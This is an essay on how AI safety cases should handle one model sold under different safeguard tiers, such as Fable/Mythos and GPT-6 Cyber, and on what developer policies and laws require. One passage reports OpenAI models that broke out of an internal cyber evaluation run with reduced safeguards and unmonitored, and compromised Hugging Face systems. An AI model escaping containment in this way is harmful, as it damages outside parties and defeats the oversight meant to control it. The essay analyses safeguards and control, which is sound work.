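# Which deployment configuration a safety case must cover when safeguards vary by customer

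## What a safety case is, and how one model is sold with different safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms, often because a regulator requires one before operation begins. The author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results or operating records. A sceptical reader can then look for a step that doesn't hold. AI developers have adopted safety cases for their most capable models, where the potential harms include large cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons.

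When developers sold an AI model to everybody with the same safeguards, meaning anything that limits misuse, the author of a safety case could leave the setting mostly unstated. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, no longer sell their strongest models that way. The public gets a version with strict safeguards, while customers the company has vetted, mostly in cybersecurity and biology, get a version with fewer. This makes sense because individual requests to find and test a security hole look much like requests to exploit one, so safeguards strict enough for the public get in the way of defenders. The author of a safety case now has to decide which version the argument covers.

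Much of the evidence in such a case comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help towards a severe harm. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of one that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model. Participants used the model on a research scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored their reports. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not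 made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

An evaluation of this kind provides a measurement, and an author still has to argue from it to a claim of safety. One way is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, regardless of its safeguards. If the model does have the capability, the author has to show instead that the safeguards keep it away from people who would misuse it. That argument depends on everything the developer has put around the model as well as on the model itself, so differences between customers start to matter.

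### The layers of a configuration

A configuration is the model's weights plus the safeguards, tools and access rules that a given user encounters. It has eight layers, roughly from the inside out: weights, refusal training, system prompt, classifiers, monitoring, data retention, tools and customer vetting.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has a copy can run it and alter it. Refusal training trains the model to refuse harmful requests by changing its weights, so a developer can't give one customer more of it than another without producing a second set of weights. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's conversation. It is much easier to change because that only requires editing text.

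Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag as dangerous. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send a query that triggers the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one that triggers the biology safeguards to Opus 5. Businesses that reach Fable through the API, the interface by which other software calls the model, have to set up that fallback themselves. A member of the public who selects Fable 5.2 in these applications can therefore get answers from any of three models, depending on the classifiers. The fallback is meant to give flagged queries a less capable model. In tests of the previous generation, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed even Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations.

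Which requests the filter redirects also changes over time. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, as described in its *Made with Fable 5.1*, it began to let the public use Fable to search for software vulnerabilities. It still redirected exploit generation, scans of compiled programs and penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). Fable 5's biology safeguards now fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than at launch, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 when Anthropic described the change in August. A safety case written for Fable 5 at its launch in June would have described a configuration that was no longer in use by September, even though the product's name had not changed.

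Monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, often after the fact. This requires stored traffic, so data retention is itself a safeguard. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default to check for misuse. It is also building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud, automated monitoring runs there, and the customer does any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.2 with no retention. Two companies can therefore buy the same model with the same classifiers, but Anthropic will have a record of a suspicious exchange for only one of them.

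Tools determine what the model can act on, and they can add or remove capability. The page for *Daybreak*, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, offers the models in a stack with Codex, which connects them to code, tests and human review, and Codex Security, which handles investigation and repair. A model in such a stack can try an attack, read the error message and try again, whereas in a plain chat window it can only suggest what to try.

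Customer vetting, the outermost layer, checks who someone is, what work they do and how well they guard their accounts. Even unvetted customers don't all get the same configuration. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot manually edit the model's earlier context while keeping the transcript of its earlier thinking. Anthropic made the change to guard against distillation, which means training another model on an advanced model's outputs to copy its abilities. Older accounts kept the ability, at least for Fable 5.1, so a safety case that refers to "the public configuration" is simplifying.

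### Two ways to make a permissive tier

An access tier is a configuration offered to one class of customers. A developer can make a permissive tier by keeping the model's weights and changing the system around them, or by training new weights.

Anthropic keeps the weights of Fable and Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is available only to customers who apply. In September, the company said Mythos 5.1 was identical to Fable 5.1 except for its more permissive safeguards.

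If the weights are identical, the refusal training is too, so Mythos still has safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent related models did. It also warns approved security customers that the model may still refuse their requests, and the classifiers may still block them, even for work their tier allows. Mythos therefore differs from a helpful-only model, which is a variant trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones and used by developers for testing.

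The same model can score differently on a test depending on its safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its production safeguards on, and when they intervened on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it. The company says this probably lowered Fable's results. The gap of about five points is modest, and would probably be wider on a benchmark made up of dangerous tasks. For the 5.2 release, Anthropic avoided this effect in the cybersecurity rows of its results table by reporting Mythos 5.2's score in the Fable 5.2 column and labeling the substitution.

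OpenAI instead fine-tuned a separate model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for security work. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower range of material. OpenAI has since released several successors, the newest being GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that looks for security holes, confirms that an attacker could use them, and has been trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. The AI news site Bot Mutiny, in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), calls it a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model.

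An assessment of a general model may not hold for a version with new weights, because further training can change both what a model is able to do and what it is willing to do, and testing the general model reveals neither change. According to OpenAI figures reported by Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while an earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 with the same research harness. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. Both comparisons are with an older generation, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the security training and how much from the newer base model. This matters for a safety case because the less the security training added, the more an author can learn about GPT-6 Cyber's abilities from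 tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### The tiers on offer in late 2026

Trusted access programmes give vetted people or organisations a tier with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's largest is for security work, and its rules are public in the support article *Cyber Verification Program*. Before October 2026, the programme had one level, which covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, all of which include Mythos.

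Defense Access is the easiest to get. It covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. It is open to companies and to individuals such as bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers. An individual needs a government photo ID, a phone in case a selfie is required, a description of the work and a paid plan. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven. Access was much narrower in September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

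Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of exploits and offensive tools. It is available only to organisations, for up to 75 named users. Testing firms must provide evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of vulnerabilities, and every applicant must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access also covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic caps it at 25 users per organisation and reviews each application with the US government.

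No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference. An approved customer may use its tier only on its own systems and for independent research, unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. That approval can cover a managed service, in which the customer's staff run the model and clients see only finished reports, or a defensive product whose users can neither direct the model nor read its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outsiders prompt the model. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester with Mythos is still subject to the biology restrictions.

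Its counterpart, the Life Sciences Verification Program, relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and development and leaves the rest in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and enrolled the first participants around the launch of Mythos 5.1. Neither programme alone relaxes both sets of safeguards, so the name "Mythos" covers at least four configurations, before counting differences in data retention.

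Customers can also use Mythos without joining either programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a human to review. In August 2026 Anthropic opened scans on Mythos 5 to every customer on a Claude Enterprise plan (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), and Mythos 5.1 replaced it in September. The software directory TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Claude Security as a third way to use the current model, alongside the two verification programmes. The product's narrow function seems to take the place of vetting, since the customer gets a scanner rather than direct access to the dangerous model inside it.

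Government customers have their own version. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 for US public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government work that US citizens operate. Teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and may use the model on data under US arms-export rules. They access it through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The October rules had limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations with an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock could not yet support human review of automated safety flags. The choice of cloud can therefore change how use is monitored within the same tier. Under the same rules, Google resells all three cyber tiers through its Agent Platform, where customers must switch on data sharing with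 Anthropic for each model and each location.

OpenAI's cyber programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into a Blue and a Red tier for defensive work and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which readily complies with authorised vulnerability research, to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The more advanced cyber model went to the higher tier, as Moon (2026) reported for Engadget in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Access to GPT-6 Cyber is more restricted still. According to TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation needs Daybreak Red, which requires single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, plus a separate approval for the model. OpenAI plans to extend it to all Daybreak Red customers.

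OpenAI runs a smaller special access programme for biologists. It reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use, then gives those it approves access to more detailed answers in dual-use areas, where the same knowledge could be used for medicine or weapons.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What the developer relaxes | What checks remain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Users on paid plans, and developers through the API and clouds | Nothing: the public baseline | Flagged queries go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5; 30-day retention by default | Anthropic |
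| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations doing security work | Limits on incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability validation | Identity or business check, multi-factor authentication, data retention, biology safeguards | Anthropic |
| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team Access | Organisations with a proven testing team, up to 75 users | Also limits on penetration testing, exploit and offensive tool development | As above, plus background checks, company devices, outbound network controls | Anthropic |
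| Cyber Verification Program, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to attack critical systems in tests, up to 25 users | Also limits on testing critical infrastructure and on the highest-severity techniques | As above, plus review with the US government, single sign-on, managed devices | Anthropic |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Mythos) | Vetted life science professionals | Biology limits on professional research and development | All other safeguards | Anthropic |
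| Claude Security (Mythos) | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos scans code and suggests patches | A fixed product; a human reviews the patches | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud | Verified US public-sector security teams | Cyber limits, by tier | Application through the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Limits on defensive cyber work | OpenAI's approval | TechRadar |
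| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Access to a more advanced cyber model | Single sign-on, multi-factor authentication | TrustList |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with further approval | A model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities | As for Daybreak Red | TrustList |
| Life science special access | Applicants whom OpenAI has reviewed | Limits on detailed dual-use answers | Blocks on weaponisation, monitoring | OpenAI |

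### Two questions, and three views on them

The question of which configuration a safety case must cover has two parts: which configuration the developer should measure capability on, and which configurations the claim of safety must hold for.

Developers already give these different answers in practice. Anthropic measured the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5.1 with the cybersecurity safeguards off, then separately had its own staff and outside testers attack the safeguards on Fable 5.1. It was acceptable for the capability measurement and the safety claim to apply to different configurations.

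A little notation makes the relation between them plain. Write C(k) for the most harmful thing a determined user could get done in configuration k, and k₀ for the same weights and tools with every safeguard off. Taking safeguards away cannot reduce what the user can do, so for every tier k with those weights and tools

C(k) ≤ C(k₀).

If C(k₀) is below the level that anyone would call dangerous, so is every C(k), and a single inability argument covers all the tiers. If C(k₀) is above that level, the inequality still holds but no longer helps, because a tier under that upper bound could be safe or disastrous. The author then needs to know who can access each tier, what the classifiers still block, and whether anyone reads the logs.

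The inequality also depends on conditions that the tiers in the table may not meet. The tested and deployed models must have the same weights, which GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra do not. The tools used in the test must be at least as good as those in the product, or a customer with a better harness may get more out of the model than the testers did. Turning every safeguard off is also difficult. Switching off the classifiers leaves the refusal training in place, while a helpful-only variant removes the refusals but is, strictly speaking, a different set of weights.

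Some findings carry over between tiers. When the first pair came out in June 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would show a similar level because the underlying model was the same. This is a fair inference for a tendency that comes from the weights. The same inference would not hold for misuse by outsiders, because the two products differ in the safeguards meant to prevent it.

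There are three views on how to answer the two questions. The first is that testing the model without safeguards covers every tier, because no customer can get more out of the model than an unrestricted tester can. The second is that the case must cover the weights themselves, because someone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers or identity checks. The third is that each tier needs its own argument, because who has access and which safeguards apply vary by tier, even when the weights are the same.

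People on all sides could accept the same test results. They disagree about what the developer still has to show when those results reveal dangerous capabilities. Such results have already appeared in cybersecurity, where OpenAI rates the capabilities of GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on its own scale, up from High for the previous model, but still sells it to customers it has approved.

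## What developers' policies and the law require an assessment to cover

Anthropic's published policy commits it to assessing models, while OpenAI's commits it to assessing deployments, which can include a change in how it offers a model it has already assessed. A customer tier is not quite a model or a deployment, so both policies leave room for argument about whether a tier with looser safeguards needs its own safety case, and the laws leave more room than the policies do.

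### Anthropic's policy: models, reviewed together

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, a system card accompanies each new model. Risk Reports, which Anthropic wants to be more thorough, come out every three to six months and cover all of the company's publicly deployed models together. Each report describes the models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication, a margin Anthropic introduced to avoid having to incorporate last-minute changes.

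For each model in scope, a Risk Report must describe the evaluations of its capabilities and behaviour and the safeguards in force. It must also analyse the risk that remains after those safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. This is close to a safety case, although Anthropic doesn't call it one. The report is organised by model, but Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share weights, could therefore reasonably appear as one entry with two sets of safeguards. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to estimate the remaining risk separately for each set.

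The scope rule also has a gap. It covers models that Anthropic has "publicly deployed", which the policy never defines, and models used inside the company that pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. A model sold only to vetted customers isn't internal and may not count as publicly deployed. This hardly matters for Mythos, because the same model is on general sale as Fable. But if Anthropic sold vetted customers a model that the public could not get in any form, the policy would not clearly require a Risk Report to cover it. The internal category wouldn't fill the gap, because it leaves out misuse by customers.

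The policy's wording most relevant to tiers is in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. One row says that if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that the model does not significantly raise the chance of lone users or small groups causing a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". "Product surfaces" is plural and unqualified, so a natural reading includes every tier, and the mention of theft means the argument should cover the weights too. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the argument should also cover malicious employees, and it has to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". The policy does not name a less restricted configuration that the argument must cover anywhere else.

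These are recommendations, though, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a firmer, public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic changed this policy in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

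The table's four thresholds concern known biological and chemical weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, where Anthropic's tiers differ most. A Risk Report may cover cyber misuse, but the policy doesn't list it among the required subjects. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover cyber offence. Anthropic published it to meet California's requirement that developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

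Anthropic's policy lists controlled exemptions for trusted customers among its safeguards. The company's current protections against biological and chemical misuse, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers, bug bounties and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The October 2024 version of the policy had a separate rule for trusted users. A system on general release had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, while internal use and deployments to "sufficiently trusted users" needed a combination of access controls and monitoring. This came close to an explicit statement that different tiers can rest on different arguments. In version 3.4 the rule appears only in the changelog, though Anthropic's promise to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3 may preserve some of it.

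Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether evaluators should switch safeguards off when measuring capability. Under the 2024 version, evaluators were supposed to match the efforts expected of real adversaries. That doesn't settle whether safeguards should be off, because some adversaries have to get past the classifiers, while others may have stolen the weights and can run the model without them. Anthropic measured the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.1 with the cyber safeguards off, although the policy's text didn't require it to.

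Whether a new assessment is required depends mostly on a model's capability. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Loosening the safeguards on an existing model does not trigger either requirement. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards that a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. The policy therefore allowed the analysis to come some months after the company split its cyber programme into three levels in October.

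### OpenAI's framework: deployments and their safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents for internal use if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also includes a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A tier with fewer safeguards also fits the description, though OpenAI doesn't list it, because the old report would have relied on safeguards that the tier removes. On the wording alone, OpenAI would have to do a new assessment for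 such a tier in a case where Anthropic could wait for its next Risk Report.

If OpenAI has found a model to be below its High threshold, a footnote ordinarily exempts fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions of it from additional safety measures. The footnote does not exempt derivatives of models at or above High. GPT-6 Cyber is a security-tuned version of Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rates Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore could not use the footnote to skip an assessment of GPT-6 Cyber.

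Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should try to approximate everything that an adversary could get out of the model. They should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate variant. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw capability out of a finished model. The estimate may therefore fall short of C(k₀), in the previous section's notation, so a reassuring result can cover every tier only if it is below the danger level by some margin.

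OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, it calls that approach "flawed" and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard. The framework therefore has two reports. The Capabilities Report records what the model can do with its refusals almost entirely removed. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a given deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

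For misuse, OpenAI allows three kinds of claim:

- **Robustness**: users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and withstands attempts to get round the refusal.
- **Usage monitoring**: automated systems and staff stop or catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access**: the people who get the model will not use it in a way that risks severe harm.

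Each plausible known route to harm needs only one of these. A public product can therefore rely mainly on robustness and monitoring, while a vetted tier of the same model relies mainly on trust. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments with little new testing, so the case for a new tier can build on earlier work.

OpenAI suggests much less evidence for trust-based access than for robustness or monitoring. To test robustness, it proposes measuring the resources a red team needs to succeed, tracking jailbreaks found in use, and offering public bounties. To test monitoring, it proposes measuring how reliably reviewers detect misuse, how quickly staff close a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. For trust-based access, it proposes only widening the group of users gradually and watching for abuse. OpenAI can check customers' identities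 and security in advance, but their intentions are harder to test, and under this method the first evidence that it misjudged a customer might be the abuse itself. This is a weakness in the framework because the most permissive tiers rely most on trust.

The 2025 framework also gives little guidance on Critical cyber capability. Its main instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it said that Astra might have done so and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports the company's explanation that most of the framework dates from December 2023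 and no longer fits the systems it is building. The 2025 text still shows what kind of argument OpenAI accepts, but it doesn't set out how strong that argument must be at Critical.

Testing without safeguards also creates a configuration that needs its own controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were "operating with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". According to OpenAI's chief scientist, whose account Constantin reports, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. No customer had access to that configuration, so a safety case that covered only customer tiers would have missed it.

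OpenAI has since put more weight on what happens before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm without them. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Staff at that stage get the same cyber and biology classifiers as the public. At external release, OpenAI adds investigations that can link suspicious activity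 across several accounts, and outside testing of its most capable models.

The same document treats Daybreak and Rosalind, OpenAI's vetted programmes for cyber defence and the life sciences, as one of the layers of protection because they keep the strongest capabilities away from attackers. Anthropic likewise lists exemptions for trusted users among its protections. This fairly describes what such programmes do for the public tier, but it doesn't establish that the vetted tier is itself safe, and an "external deployment" stage doesn't distinguish between the two tiers. The research stage can also involve more powerful setups than any customer gets, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI had working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

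OpenAI uses the term "safety case" for yet another object, a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". A customer's tier has little bearing on whether a training run is safe.

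### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. A model's capability triggers the review, but the safety case concerns the safeguards around a launch, so the framework considers both the model and the launch, the two objects of assessment that Anthropic and OpenAI favour.

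Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how a safety case against misuse might work. If evaluations show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, the developer can use that as the argument. If the model has them, the developer has to use security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards in the model to keep them from threat actors, and have a red team test whether those measures work. Access restrictions are one part of the second argument, so a developer that relaxes the other parts for a vetted customer relies more on the restrictions.

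Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the threat scenarios that could lead to them. If a model would significantly help bring about one of those scenarios, Meta rates its risk as high, doesn't release it, and limits access to a small research team until safeguards reduce the risk. The framework treats release as a yes-or-no decision, so it gives little guidance to a developer that wants to sell the same model to different customers on different terms.

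### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report.

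California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a sale to twenty vetted firms counts just as a public launch does. The phrase "substantially modified" is harder to apply because the law does not define it. Further training, as with GPT-6 Cyber, plausibly qualifies, but switching off some classifiers while leaving the weights unchanged plausibly doesn't, because the customer gets the same model. A developer could therefore offer a much more permissive tier without being required to produce a new report. SB 53 does not specify whether developers should test with safeguards off, and it has no separate rules for trusted customers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as using it, which makes theft of the weights relevant.

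New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's approach, which centres on publishing a framework and reporting incidents. Neither state has settled which tier of safeguards an assessment must describe.

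The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main pre-training run, and later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model. On that reading, Fable and Mythos are one model, and Astra and GPT-6 Cyber may also be a single model.

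The Code also lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the developer has already assessed in full. The comparison covers safeguards and the tools a model can use as well as its capabilities. It seems, then, that a full assessment of Mythos could support Fable, which has the same weights and more safeguards, but an assessment of Fable could not support Mythos on the risks that Fable's extra safeguards address. None of the company policies discussed above makes this asymmetry as clear.

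Under the Code, evaluators' tests should match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. The Code also lists limiting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. Developers must update their report on a model when they have reason to think that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. A new access tier could give them such a reason even if the model's weights stay the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has turned these requirements into a template for companies in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

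OpenAI addresses California and EU requirements in a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current law, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* takes the parts relevant to specific legal duties. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, plus some internal models where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. It also defines its scope by model, so it is less specific about deployments than the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

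The strongest government intervention so far did not distinguish between tiers. According to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were available again by 1 July. Fable's stricter safeguards did not exempt it. In effect, the order applied to the model that the two products shared, even though Anthropic had built them to carry different levels of risk.

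The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | What the developer assesses | Capability tests with safeguards off | Trusted customers | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Publicly deployed models together, plus some internal ones | Silent | Controlled exemptions count among the safeguards | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |
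| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Each new or updated deployment | Yes, on a version that hardly ever refuses | Trust is one of three permitted claims | A new deployment, or a significant change in conditions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A model at a critical level, with its safeguards, before launch | Tests aim to draw out full capability | Access restrictions count among the safeguards | A new model, or a meaningful gain in capability |
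| EU Code of Practice | A model across its life cycle | Tests must match realistic attackers | Vetted access counts among the safeguards | The earlier justification no longer holds; six months for the most capable models |
| California SB 53 | A frontier model available to any third party | Silent | No separate provision | A new or "substantially modified" model |

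## The view that testing the model without safeguards covers every tier

A developer that wants one argument to cover every customer can test the model without safeguards. If skilled testers can't do serious harm with it, the developer doesn't have to prove that the safeguards work, or rewrite the safety case each time it adjusts a classifier.

### From one test to every tier

Write T for the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous in some field. As before, C(k) is the most harmful thing a determined user could get done in configuration k, and k₀ is the same model with every safeguard off. Write M for the capability that testers measured in k₀, and m for a margin that allows for anything they failed to bring out. The argument has three premises:

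1. Safeguards only subtract, so no tier lets a user do more than the unrestricted model would: C(k) ≤ C(k₀).
2. The testers came within the margin of the model's full capability: C(k₀) ≤ M + m.
3. Even with the margin added, the result is below the danger level: M + m < T.

Put together, they give

C(k) ≤ C(k₀) ≤ M + m < T

for every tier k, which is an inability argument for all of them at once. Capability isn't really a single number, so nobody can calculate m precisely, but the inequality shows what an author has to defend. The quality of the safeguards doesn't appear in it. A developer could switch off a classifier or add a new tier next year, and the argument would still hold as long as the weights and tools stayed the same. The bound applies to one user at a time, though, so it suits catastrophic harms better than fraud, where many small crimes add up.

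Anthropic argues in roughly this way about new biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two danger levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

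If that judgement is right, it holds for the public using Fable and for life scientists using Mythos, regardless of the classifiers. It doesn't extend to known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a virology test with images, where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic therefore treats the model as having reached CB-1 and relies on classifiers, access controls and security against theft. An inability argument always concerns a particular threshold, so it can hold for a model at one threshold and fail at another.

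The CB-2 judgement is also close. Anthropic called its conclusion about Mythos 5, the previous model, much less clear than its conclusions about earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted dual-use biology research on both generations even though it had concluded that neither reached the threshold. Anthropic would have less need for those restrictions if it fully trusted the inability argument, so it is in effect using them to compensate for a margin below the threshold that it can't measure.

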